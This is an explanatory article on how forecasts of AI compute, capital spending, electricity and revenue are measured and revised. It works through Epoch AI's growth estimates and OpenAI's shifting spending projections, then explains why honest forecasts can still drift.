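# How and why forecasts of AI compute and deployment are revised

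## What is forecast, in what units, and by whom

Artificial intelligence runs on large numbers of specialised chips. Their computing power, called compute, limits what developers can train and how many people they can serve. A forecast of AI compute estimates how much of it will exist at some date, or how much a single model will use. A forecast of deployment estimates how many people and firms will use AI and what they will pay for it. Companies, banks, research institutes and energy agencies all publish these forecasts and replace them often, some every quarter. Anyone who plans by a forecast therefore has to judge how much the next edition will change, and whether the direction of that change is already predictable.

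The quantities form a chain. Companies spend money on chips and buildings, and the chips draw electricity. Developers divide the installed chips between research, training and serving users. Users' payments help finance the next round of spending. A forecaster can start with any of these quantities, but needs a conversion factor to estimate the next, and each conversion adds its own error.

### From capital spending to revenue

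Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, buildings and power equipment. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend in 2026 and got $720–740 billion as of late October. Analysts often call these four the hyperscalers, meaning companies that build very large data centres. *AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, also counts Oracle as a hyperscaler, so readers need to know which companies a "hyperscaler total" includes to interpret it. Not all the money becomes computing power in the same year. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), some of it goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity and to the upkeep of existing systems.

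Forecasters count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a chip Nvidia released in 2022, because a new chip does several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

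Compute is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates the H100 chip at about 15,800 on a scale that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. At 8 bits, that is just under 2,000 trillion operations per second. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it, rather than a rate. If 100,000 H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit rate, they would perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

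Even the amount of compute that already exists is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million H100e were running at that date if the lag between delivery and operation was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. Estimates for the same day can therefore range from 12 million to 20 million H100e even when they use the same sales figures.

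Another weakness of the unit is that it counts arithmetic but leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter when a model serves users. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Electricity forecasts use two units. Gigawatts (GW) measure how much power a site can draw at one moment. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the energy a site consumes over a period. One gigawatt used continuously for a year comes to 8.76 TWh, so OpenAI's 1.9 GW could consume at most about 17 TWh a year, and less if chips stand idle. Comparing a developer's gigawatts with an energy agency's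 terawatt-hours therefore requires an assumption about how much of their capacity the sites use on average. Gigawatt figures also depend on whether they cover only the chips or the whole data centre, which typically draws about twice the chips' rated power because servers, networking and cooling need power too.

AI developers divide their compute between inference, the running of finished models for users, and research and development. OpenAI's split was roughly even in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's compute that year came to about $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference. The research and training figure covers much more than the cost of training one model. Denain and Wu point out that developers run many experiments, generate synthetic data, and train models they never release before the final run that produces a named model. A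 forecast of total compute is therefore little guide to the size of the largest training run unless it includes an assumption about how developers will divide the total.

Revenue is the last link in the chain, and AI developers usually quote it as a run rate. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) defines this as recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, and reports that OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. When revenue grows this fast, the run rate depends heavily on which recent period is extrapolated. Anthropic took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). Four times that is about $19 billion, but the company's run rate at the end of the quarter was $30 billion. The nine-month and half-year totals in Mint's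 *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* imply revenue of about $17 billion for the third quarter, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, compared with $33 billion for the full nine months.

Measures of use are defined even more loosely. The common unit for consumer products is weekly users, the people who use a product at least once in seven days. Epoch AI gives OpenAI around one billion users without specifying the period, and a monthly count would be higher than a weekly one. For businesses, forecasters use the share of firms that have adopted AI, which depends on the threshold for adoption. Anthropic told investors that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had each brought it at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. That share isn't comparable with the percentage from a survey that asks firms of every size whether they use AI at all.

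Revenue does not yet cover the spending it is supposed to finance. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, puts the combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) of Google, Meta and Amazon at minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. Lenders and shareholders fill the gap because they expect revenue to grow. Revenue forecasts are therefore one cause of capex, and revising them can change it.

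### Growth factors and doubling times

Most of these quantities grow exponentially, so forecasters describe them with a yearly growth factor or a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives doubling times for growth factors in the range that compute forecasters discuss.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after 2 years | Multiple after 5 years |
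|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 6× | 98× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 9× | 243× |
| 3.3× | 7.0 months | 11× | 391× |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 16× | 1,024× |

The first and third rows match published estimates. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. It had earlier found that total available capacity had grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. The doubling times differ by two months, which has a fairly small effect over two years but amounts to a factor of four over five years.

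The two figures measure different things, so neither is a revision of the other. The lower figure is the growth rate of additions since 2024, while the higher is the growth rate of the whole stock over a period that includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year. A forecaster who extends either rate to 2030 is choosing which past period to treat as normal, and that choice is seldom visible in the published forecast.

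Growth factors for one quantity, such as spending, can also be converted into growth factors for another, such as computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that capital expenditure by the largest data-centre builders is growing about 70% a year and that chips are becoming about 30% more cost-effective a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives growth in computing capacity of about 2.2× a year, within the 2–3× range that Epoch AI considers plausible.

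A few companies' compute cannot grow faster than the world total for long. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Soon afterwards they can grow no faster than the total, so at least one of the two trends has to change, and a forecast that extends both will need revising by roughly then.

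### Who publishes forecasts

Research institutes such as Epoch AI publish databases of what already exists and project trends from them. These starting points are also estimates. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) explain how they estimate the number of AI chips sold by AMD, a competitor of Nvidia. AMD has said that it sold more than $5 billion of them in 2024. The researchers allocate that revenue across quarters and chip models, then divide by prices drawn from analysts and the press, such as $10,000–15,000 for that year's main model. In most of the database's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. A projection may therefore change because expectations about the future have changed, or only because researchers have revised their estimates of what already exists.

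On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, volunteers enter probabilities and dates, and the site combines them into one number. Forecasting panels put the same questions to chosen experts or to people with a good record on earlier questions. These forecasters rarely publish a model of the supply chain, so readers can see that the median has moved but not which assumption caused the change.

Chip makers forecast in dollars and over short horizons, typically revenue for the next quarter. Financial analysts look further ahead. Bank of America expects hyperscalers' capex to reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Other analysts use physical inputs to forecast chip output. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that 1.1–1.4 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips would be produced that year, based on the packaging capacity that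 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had allotted to them. You et al. now consider a total of about 2 million more likely, which would make the bank's forecast too low, but their figure is also an estimate, and Amazon has not published the true count.

Energy agencies such as the International Energy Agency forecast yearly consumption in terawatt-hours for whole countries, often a decade or more ahead. Utilities and grid operators care more about peak demand in their own territory, in gigawatts, because the peak determines how many power stations and lines they must build.

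AI developers also forecast their own growth for prospective investors. OpenAI's internal forecast is that its data-centre capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and called it probably too low. Anthropic knows its order book better than any outsider does, but it also had an incentive to be optimistic because it was selling shares.

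### Who relies on the numbers

Developers sign contracts for compute based on their forecasts. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That $70.7 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter pace. The company owes the money even if growth stalls. Developers whose forecasts were too low had to turn customers away or pay more for compute. Axios reported in April 2026 that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand, and Epoch AI noted a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips that year.

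Investors bear the same risk indirectly. Finance.ua reported that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost nearly $900 billion in combined market value after the October 2026 quarterly results. The main reason given was worry about the cost of AI, though a slowdown in Google's search business contributed to the largest fall.

Grid planners have to commit to power stations and lines years before the demand arrives. If they overestimate demand, other customers may pay for capacity that nobody needs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the risk of underestimating it, which is that finished chips sit in warehouses waiting for a grid connection.

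Regulators depend on forecasts of training compute because several governments base legal duties on how much compute a model's training used. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A regulator that underestimates growth in training compute will have far too few staff to examine the models above such a threshold.

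People who forecast AI progress use compute as an input, so an error in the growth rate of compute becomes an error in the predicted date. If a capability needs 100 times today's computing capacity, the world will reach that capacity in about five years at 2.5× growth a year, and in a little under four at 3.3×.

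## What counts as a revision

A forecaster who publishes a new number may have changed their view of the future, or only what they are counting. News reports rarely distinguish the two, so a record of revisions needs exact terms.

### Vintages, revisions and errors

A vintage is one dated edition of a forecast. Several vintages make up a fixed-target forecast if they all predict the same quantity for the same date. The revision between two vintages is the later figure minus the earlier one. The forecast error of a vintage is the outcome minus that vintage's figure. If F₁ and F₂ are successive vintages and Y is the outcome, then

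Y − F₁ = (F₂ − F₁) + (Y − F₂)

The error in the first version of a forecast is the revision plus whatever error remains after it. If a forecast starts too low, the forecaster either raises it before the target date or misses by the full amount at the end. For quantities that grow exponentially, ratios are more useful than differences. If the forecast is 20 million H100e and the outcome is 30 million, the error is a factor of 1.5.

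In May 2026, OpenAI projected that its free cash flow for 2026–2030 would be minus $305 billion, and in July it projected minus $278 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. The change is a revision of plus $27 billion because both forecasts cover the same company, quantity and years. Nobody can calculate the forecast error until the end of 2030.

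According to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026), OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 against a projection of $10 billion, and spent $8 billion against a target of $9 billion. The error in the revenue projection was plus $3 billion. The $8 billion is probably cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeded income, since total spending of $8 billion would have left OpenAI with a profit.

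The $8 billion outcome also shows that whether a forecast was too high or too low depends on which version of it is used. Fortune (2025) reported in September that OpenAI expected to spend more than $8 billion that year, about $1.5 billion more than it had projected earlier. If both reports cover the same kind of spending, the outcome was $1 billion below the target but about $1.5 billion above the earlier projection. A critic could therefore argue that OpenAI overestimates or underestimates its costs by choosing which figure to cite.

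Many published series forecast a different period in each edition. A bank that forecasts "next year's" capital spending every January will publish a higher number each time if spending is growing, even if every forecast is exactly right. The rise from one January to the next is expected growth, and it does not show whether the bank revised its forecast for any given year.

### Statements that resemble forecasts

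A forecast is what its author expects to happen, and it should change when the evidence changes. A scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions, which its author may not have thought likely. The author may replace it because other assumptions have become more interesting.

A target is what an organisation wants to achieve. In November 2025 OpenAI was aiming for 36 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of the decade, according to Fortune (2025). A company can lower a target like that because it has less money or a new strategy, and can keep it for years after its staff have stopped expecting to meet it.

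A contractual commitment changes when somebody signs, amends or cancels a contract. OpenAI's agreement with Amazon was worth $38 billion in late 2025. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足* that it later grew to $138 billion over eight years. OpenAI's forecast of its total spending may not have changed, because the company could have planned all along to buy that capacity from someone. A company's total commitments can therefore rise steeply without any change in its forecast.

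Guidance is a company's published estimate of its future revenue or spending, usually for a quarter or a year. Managers who expect investors to punish the company for missing its guidance have a reason to set it below what they expect. They can then raise it as they become more certain, even if their central estimate hasn't changed.

A company's projection of its own compute spending is partly a plan and partly a forecast, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of these classes. OpenAI, for example, decides how much computing power to order, but it has to forecast how much it will be able to afford and how much suppliers can deliver.

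### Four parts of an apparent revision

Most forecasts of compute start from an estimate of what exists and multiply it by a growth rate. If S is the starting amount and g is the yearly growth factor, the forecast for n years ahead is S × gⁿ. The ratio between two vintages for the same date then has four parts:

F₂ ÷ F₁ = (change in the measured start) × (change in scope) × (g₂ ÷ g₁)ⁿ × (change in conditions or plans)

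Suppose a forecaster learns that the world had 20% more chips than previously thought, starts counting a chip maker that adds another 10%, and cuts the expected growth rate from 3× to 2.7× a year. Over three years, the lower growth rate alone reduces the forecast by 27%. But the published number falls by only about 4%, because 1.2 × 1.1 × 0.73 is about 0.96, even though the forecaster has become considerably more pessimistic about growth.

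An error in the starting data or the scope shifts the whole forecast by the same proportion, while an error in the growth rate compounds each year. A separate factor covers events the growth rate doesn't capture, such as a new contract, a change in export rules or a decision to postpone a site.

The two vintages often start from different dates, so comparing them requires extending the earlier one to the later starting date and looking at the gap. The gap can come from new estimates of old quarters, which mean the starting data have changed, or from quarters that have happened since, in which growth differed from the forecast.

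### Seven months or nine

In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 9 January 2026, You, Somala, Edelman and Emberson estimated that global AI computing capacity was growing 3.3× a year, doubling every 7 months. On 29 October, Juniewicz and You published Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5× a year, a doubling every 9 months. Both estimates describe past growth and become forecasts only when somebody extends them. Over three years, capacity would grow about 36× at the January rate and 16× at the October rate. Even the bottom of January's 90% confidence interval, 2.7× a year, gives about 20×.

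Epoch AI's January figure of 3.3× is a growth rate of additions, like the October estimate, although its label suggests that it measures the whole stock. According to the method note, the researchers fitted a trend to the H100e sold in each quarter.

If the January estimate had measured the whole stock, it would have been higher for that reason alone, because growth in a stock slows later than growth in additions. Suppose companies add 1 unit of capacity in the first year and 6 in the second, and that additions then grow 2.5-fold a year, to 15 and 37.5. The stock goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5, so in the last two years it grows 3.1-fold and 2.7-fold, still faster than additions. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the global stock similarly tripled while newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold.

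Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the fitting window. In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, quarterly sales in H100e grew 5.9× between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023. Epoch AI's October estimate gave roughly 6× for 2023, so the researchers had hardly changed their view of that year and had only stopped including it in the trend. Starting the fit in 2024, with the January data and method otherwise unchanged, gives 2.7× a year. On a logarithmic scale, the later start accounts for nearly three quarters of the fall from 3.3× to 2.5×.

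The set of companies covered also affects the trend. Epoch AI's series starts in 2022 for Nvidia and Google but only in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Sales from those three companies all enter the series in the first quarter of 2024, which steepens any trend line that begins earlier. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because it puts the three at less than 10% of chip production in that quarter, but its data table of 28 January 2026 implies that they made up about 25% of the quarter's H100e. Amazon accounts for more than half of that share, and Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's chips.

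Fitting trends to that table up to the third quarter of 2025, with and without the three late arrivals, gives these growth rates per year:

| Makers included | From the start of 2022 | From the start of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.9× | 2.7× |
| Nvidia and Google only | 3.5× | 2.9× |

The 3.9× is higher than the published 3.3× but within the published estimate's confidence interval. The table is also almost three weeks newer than that estimate, so the researchers may have fitted somewhat different numbers. With only Nvidia and Google in the data, moving the start of the window to 2024 lowers estimated growth about half as much as it does with all five makers. The apparent effect of the window is therefore partly due to a change in which makers the series covers.

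The remaining step, from 2.7× to 2.5×, reflects another year of data and any new estimates of earlier quarters. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth was slowing further, but it wasn't statistically significant. The drop may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. On 4 November Somala and You reported that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips had doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100e, so the next estimate could easily be higher.

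A trend fitted only to data from 2024 onward would have predicted growth of about 20× over three years using the January data, and 16× using the October data. The new data therefore support a reduction of about a fifth. The rest of the fall from 36× depends on whether the trend should include 2023, which forecasters could already have debated in January. Excluding 2023 makes sense if the rush for chips after ChatGPT's launch was a one-off. But a short window contains few quarters, so forecasters who rely on it can mistake a pause between products for a lasting slowdown.

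Several other estimates are easy to confuse because they have similar doubling times. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. An older Epoch AI estimate, which covers only Nvidia's chips, puts growth at 2.3× a year since 2019. Listing 2.3×, 3.3× and 2.5× together would make it look as if a forecast had risen and then fallen, although the first figure covers only one company and a much longer period.

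### OpenAI's compute plans

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare because most of them came from unnamed sources or leaked presentations, with little detail about what they include. Fortune reported in September 2025 that the company expected computing costs of more than $150 billion from 2025 through 2030. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later spoke of a commitment to spend $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing resources. The Reuters report carried by Business Standard gives no end year for it. In February 2026 a source told Reuters that OpenAI was targeting about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030.

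The earlier figure is a total of commitments with no stated end, while the February figure is a projection that stops in 2030. The two amounts therefore don't establish a reduction, although some outlets reported one, including National Technology News in *OpenAI cuts compute spending target to $600bn by 2030*. The investor Tunguz added up seven of OpenAI's supply contracts and got $1.15 trillion for 2025–2035. He then spread the total over those years, in what he called a guess, which implies that roughly $640–690 billion would fall due by the end of 2030. On that timetable, OpenAI could have kept every contract and still told investors a number close to $600 billion.

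At the price implied by $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts, however, $600 billion buys about 13 gigawatts, far less than the 36 gigawatts OpenAI had been aiming for by the end of the decade. That suggests a smaller or later build-out, unless other companies pay for the buildings and chips and OpenAI rents them over many years. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that partners do finance much of the construction. The published figures are compatible with either a real cut or no cut, so the pair doesn't belong in a record of revisions.

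On 22 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's projected spending on computing power through 2030 had risen to about $750 billion, from roughly $600 billion earlier in the year (carried by Mint as *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*). The Journal attributed the increase to new agreements with cloud providers, which makes it a change of plan, whatever OpenAI's reasons for wanting more capacity.

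In September the Financial Times reported that OpenAI expected to spend still more, about $856 billion, on computing power and infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. The other totals that Tom's Hardware gives for 2026–2030 confirm that the $856 billion covers those years, since revenue of $840 billion, minus $856 billion for computing and $262 billion for everything else, leaves exactly minus $278 billion.

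| Date of the figure | Amount | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2025 | Over $150 billion | 2025–2030 | Projected computing costs | Fortune |
| 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | No end year given | Commitment for 30 GW | Business Standard |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Through 2030 | Target for total compute spending | Business Standard |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Through 2030 | Projected spending on computing power | Mint |
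| July 2026, published in September | About $856 billion | 2026–2030 | Projected spending on computing power and infrastructure | CNA |

The change from $600 billion to $750 billion is a true revision, an increase of 25%, because both figures cover the same company's computing through the same year and the person who supplied the second compared it directly with the first.

The increase from $750 billion to $856 billion probably isn't a revision. Both figures date from July, and the larger has a broader label, so some or all of the $106 billion difference may be infrastructure that the smaller figure leaves out. Stan raises the same doubt about the 43% rise from February's $600 billion to $856 billion. OpenAI may also have updated its projection within the month, but nobody has published the two versions side by side.

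The rise from $150 billion to $600 billion is more plausibly a revision than the supposed cut that made headlines. Both figures cover OpenAI's own computing costs through 2030. The February report gives no starting year, but this hardly matters. If the $8 billion for 2025 was cash burn, OpenAI's entire cash spending that year was about $21 billion, a small fraction of either total. The main weakness of the comparison is that "more than $150 billion" is only a lower bound. That figure could also cover a narrower class of costs. Even so, OpenAI's projection had probably grown several-fold in the roughly five months before reporters described it as lower.

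### Building a fair revision table

A revision table needs a separate row for each combination of forecaster, quantity, group of companies and target date. HSBC projected in November 2025 that OpenAI would face a funding shortfall of $207 billion by 2030, as Fortune reported. Eight months later, OpenAI projected free cash flow of minus $278 billion. These figures come from different forecasters and measure related but different quantities, so the difference between them is not a revision. Totals of hyperscalers' capital spending can also rise without a revision if an analyst adds Oracle to the group.

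A forecast's target date can be unclear because reporters use "by 2030" loosely. In February 2026 OpenAI expected more than $280 billion in "total revenue by 2030", in Business Standard's words. The July presentation forecast $350 billion for 2030 alone and $840 billion for the five years together. OpenAI therefore raised its forecast by up to a quarter if the February figure is for 2030 alone, or as much as tripled it if the figure is cumulative. The compiler should leave a row this ambiguous empty until someone finds the original wording. Growth rates also need a target date, so the compiler should convert them into levels for a stated quarter before comparing them.

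Each vintage should carry the date the forecaster made it, with the publication date in a separate column. The $856 billion figure was about two months old when it appeared. Smith (2025) reported in November that OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, based on documents from that summer. Sorting by publication date can put vintages in the wrong order and make a difference in scope look like a trend.

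When a forecaster changes a definition, whoever compiles the table should recalculate the earlier forecast under the new definition or start a new row. Commitments and targets belong in separate tables from forecasts, even when one company publishes all three.

The table of revisions should also include vintages that repeat the previous number. On 9 September 2026 the New York Times still gave OpenAI's projection as about $750 billion, according to 鲍 and 张. That report may only have repeated the July figure, but if it reflected a fresh check with the company, it counts as a revision of zero. Journalists have little reason to write about unchanged forecasts, so a table compiled only from headlines will make forecasts look less stable than they are.

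## When steady drift shows bias and when it does not

A simple argument for raising today's forecasts of AI compute and deployment has three premises:

- Forecasters have mostly revised their figures upward.
- An unbiased forecast does not drift in a predictable direction, so the earlier forecasts were biased.
- The same bias is still present.

If all three are true, readers should raise the current figures now instead of waiting for the forecasters to do it. Two are factual claims about what forecasters have done and whether they still do it. The third, about drift, comes from probability theory, and it holds for too few forecasts to support the argument.

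### Why a mean forecast should not drift

Suppose AI compute will grow at a constant rate for three years, either 5× a year (probability 0.3) or 2× a year (probability 0.7). Total growth will be either 125× or 8×, so the mean forecast is 0.3 × 125 + 0.7 × 8 = 43.1×.

Now suppose that next year's chip sales will reveal the true rate. The forecaster will then either raise the forecast by 81.9, to 125×, or cut it by 35.1, to 8×. Weighted by their probabilities, the two revisions cancel out:

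0.3 × 81.9 − 0.7 × 35.1 = 0

If the possible upward and downward revisions, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, did not cancel out, today's forecast would be inconsistent with those probabilities, and the forecaster could correct it without waiting for news.

The same holds for any quantity Y. Suppose the news will be either s₁ or s₂. The probability of each outcome y today is already a weighted average of its probabilities after the news:

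p(y) = p(s₁) × p(y | s₁) + p(s₂) × p(y | s₂)

Multiplying both sides by y and adding up over all the outcomes gives

E[Y] = p(s₁) × E[Y | s₁] + p(s₂) × E[Y | s₂]

Today's expected value is therefore the average of tomorrow's possible expected values, a result called the law of iterated expectations. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) states it for beliefs, where Y is 1 if a hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who expects to see weak evidence for a hypothesis must also allow a small chance of strong evidence against it.

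The law fixes the average revision but not how often forecasts rise or fall. In the growth example, the forecaster will cut the mean forecast with probability 0.7. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2022) gives the example of a start-up's value. Most start-ups fail, so an honest estimate of the company's expected value will usually fall but occasionally rise enormously. Counting upward and downward revisions is therefore a poor test of bias, because it ignores their sizes.

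In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) turned the law into a test for published forecasts. He calls a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available when it was made. A weaker standard requires only that it use the information in past forecasts, in which case each revision should be uncorrelated with earlier ones. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and concluded that forecasters were slow to incorporate shocks and avoided large, rapid changes.

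The three-premise argument requires a bias in which the average revision is above zero, and correlated revisions alone do not establish this. Slow forecasters follow rises with more rises and cuts with more cuts, and over a long period these may balance. Their slowness justifies raising a forecast that has just gone up and lowering one that has just come down, but it does not justify raising forecasts in general.

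### Honest forecasts that drift

Many forecasters report a median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. In the growth example the median is 8×, because slow growth is more likely than not. It stays at 8× if growth proves slow and jumps to 125× if growth proves fast. An honest forecaster who reports the median can therefore only revise upward, and has a 30% chance of raising the forecast almost sixteenfold.

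| Number reported | Today | If growth is fast | If growth is slow | Average revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8× | 125× | 8× | +35 |
| Geometric mean | 18× | 125× | 8× | +25, but zero in logarithms |
| Mean | 43× | 125× | 8× | 0 |

The right way to average ratios between forecasts is the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the outcomes. Measured this way, an unbiased mean forecast drifts down, from 43× to a typical value of 18×. Upward drift in ratios is therefore stronger evidence of bias in a mean forecast than in a median forecast.

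A reader who has only the median but needs the mean should use a number higher than the median. How much higher depends on how uncertain the growth rate is today and how lopsided that uncertainty is, which may not be possible to tell from past revisions.

Forecasts can also rise as time passes without a rare disaster. Suppose computing capacity will reach 100 units in three years unless a disruption, such as a war that stops chip exports, holds it to 20. The chance of a disruption is 10% a year. The mean forecast starts at 78 units, then rises to 85 after one quiet year, 92 after two and 100 after three. The probability of three quiet years is 73%, so an unbiased forecaster will probably raise the forecast every year. A reader who raised the first forecast because of this pattern would be leaving out the risk of disruption. Similarly, Lewis notes that forecasters often lower their probability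 that an event will happen by a deadline, because each uneventful week leaves less time.

A conditional forecast describes what will happen if some assumption holds. *Why forecast* uses the example of a smoker, for whom an unconditional forecast gives the date of death and a conditional one gives how many years smoking takes off their life. Suppose an agency forecasts 10 GW of data-centre demand on the assumption that authorities approve no more sites. If there is a 60% chance that they will approve sites for another 5 GW before the next edition, the expected revision is 3 GW upward, even though the agency made no mistake. Anyone planning for actual demand should add the 3 GW because of the likely approvals, whether or not earlier forecasts were revised upward.

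Forecasters who fear one kind of error more than the other adjust their forecasts to make it less likely. Suppose a company's managers believe that falling short of their revenue guidance is four times as bad as beating it by the same amount. They should then set guidance that they have an 80% chance of reaching. If they expect revenue of 100, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 20, they will publish 83. As the standard deviation falls to 10 and then 5, they will raise the figure to 92 and then 96, although they have expected 100 all along. With the same expectation and standard deviations, a grid planner who fears shortages four times as much as idle power stations would lower a demand forecast from 117 to 108 and then 104. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) considers how Nordhaus's test relates to rationality when losses are lopsided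 in this way.

Clements also recommends pooling forecasts of different events when each has only a few vintages, because a larger sample gives the test more power. Pooling can mislead if one shock moves many series at once. Suppose ten forecasters each raise their figures for capital spending, chip sales and electricity demand after a jump in chip orders. If the thirty revisions were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all would go up would be about one in a billion. If a single shock, equally likely to be up or down, moved them all in the same direction, the chance would be one in two. AI forecasts are especially prone to this problem because the quantities belong to one supply chain. A tester should count the separate shocks, which are far fewer than the revisions.

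Even a mean forecast can drift for years when the forecaster has to learn the growth rate from the data. Suppose a forecaster expects compute to double every year and gives that expectation as much weight as two years of observations, but compute then quadruples every year. If the forecaster averages the number of doublings, the estimated annual growth rate rises from 2× to 2.5×, 2.8× and 3× over the first three years. Every revision is upward, yet the forecaster has used each observation correctly. The no-drift rule holds only on average across all the growth rates that seemed possible at the start, so forecasts can still drift under the one that turns out to be true.

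Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson show in *Learning about the Long Run* (2024) that such learning can explain real forecast errors. Professional forecasts are biased, and both past errors and revisions help predict later errors. Farmer and colleagues reproduced these patterns by simulating forecasters who updated correctly but did not know the model behind the data. Their simulations account for professional forecasts of interest rates and official US forecasts of economic growth. In an earlier version of the paper, they argue that inattention is an unlikely explanation because professionals follow the data constantly.

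An error that looks predictable afterwards may have been hard to correct at the time. Farmer and colleagues cite the economist Anna Cieslak's point that someone studying old forecasts already knows which statistical relationship to look for. In *Can You Improve Upon the GDP Forecasts of Professional Forecasters*, Croushore (2025) examined forecasters' apparent failure to make full use of information about monetary policy. When he used only the data available at each date, he found it hard to use this failure to improve on their forecasts.

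Shrinking revisions distinguish learning from a fixed bias. When the true growth rate is constant, forecasters who are learning revise their estimate of it by less as observations accumulate, as in the example. If AI forecasters keep raising their estimated growth rates by the same amount every year, either the true rate is rising or they are giving new data too little weight.

### How far a foreseeable revision can go

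In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) applies the no-drift rule to the probability that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend will cause an existential catastrophe. He noticed that many people became more worried after trying GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released that year. Trying it gave them a reason to change their minds only if it was better than they had expected, because anyone who expected such a good system should already have taken it into account.

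He considers somebody who gives GPT-6, then a distant prospect, an 80% chance of being "scary smart". This person puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 42% overall. The estimate is therefore 80% likely to rise, but only by 8 points, and the 20% chance of a 32-point fall balances this.

The rule also limits how likely large rises can be. A credence, the probability a person assigns to something, should have at most a 1-in-x chance of ever becoming x times as high. If someone at 5% had more than a 50% chance of reaching 10%, the average of their future credences would exceed 5%, because credences can't fall below zero to offset the rise.

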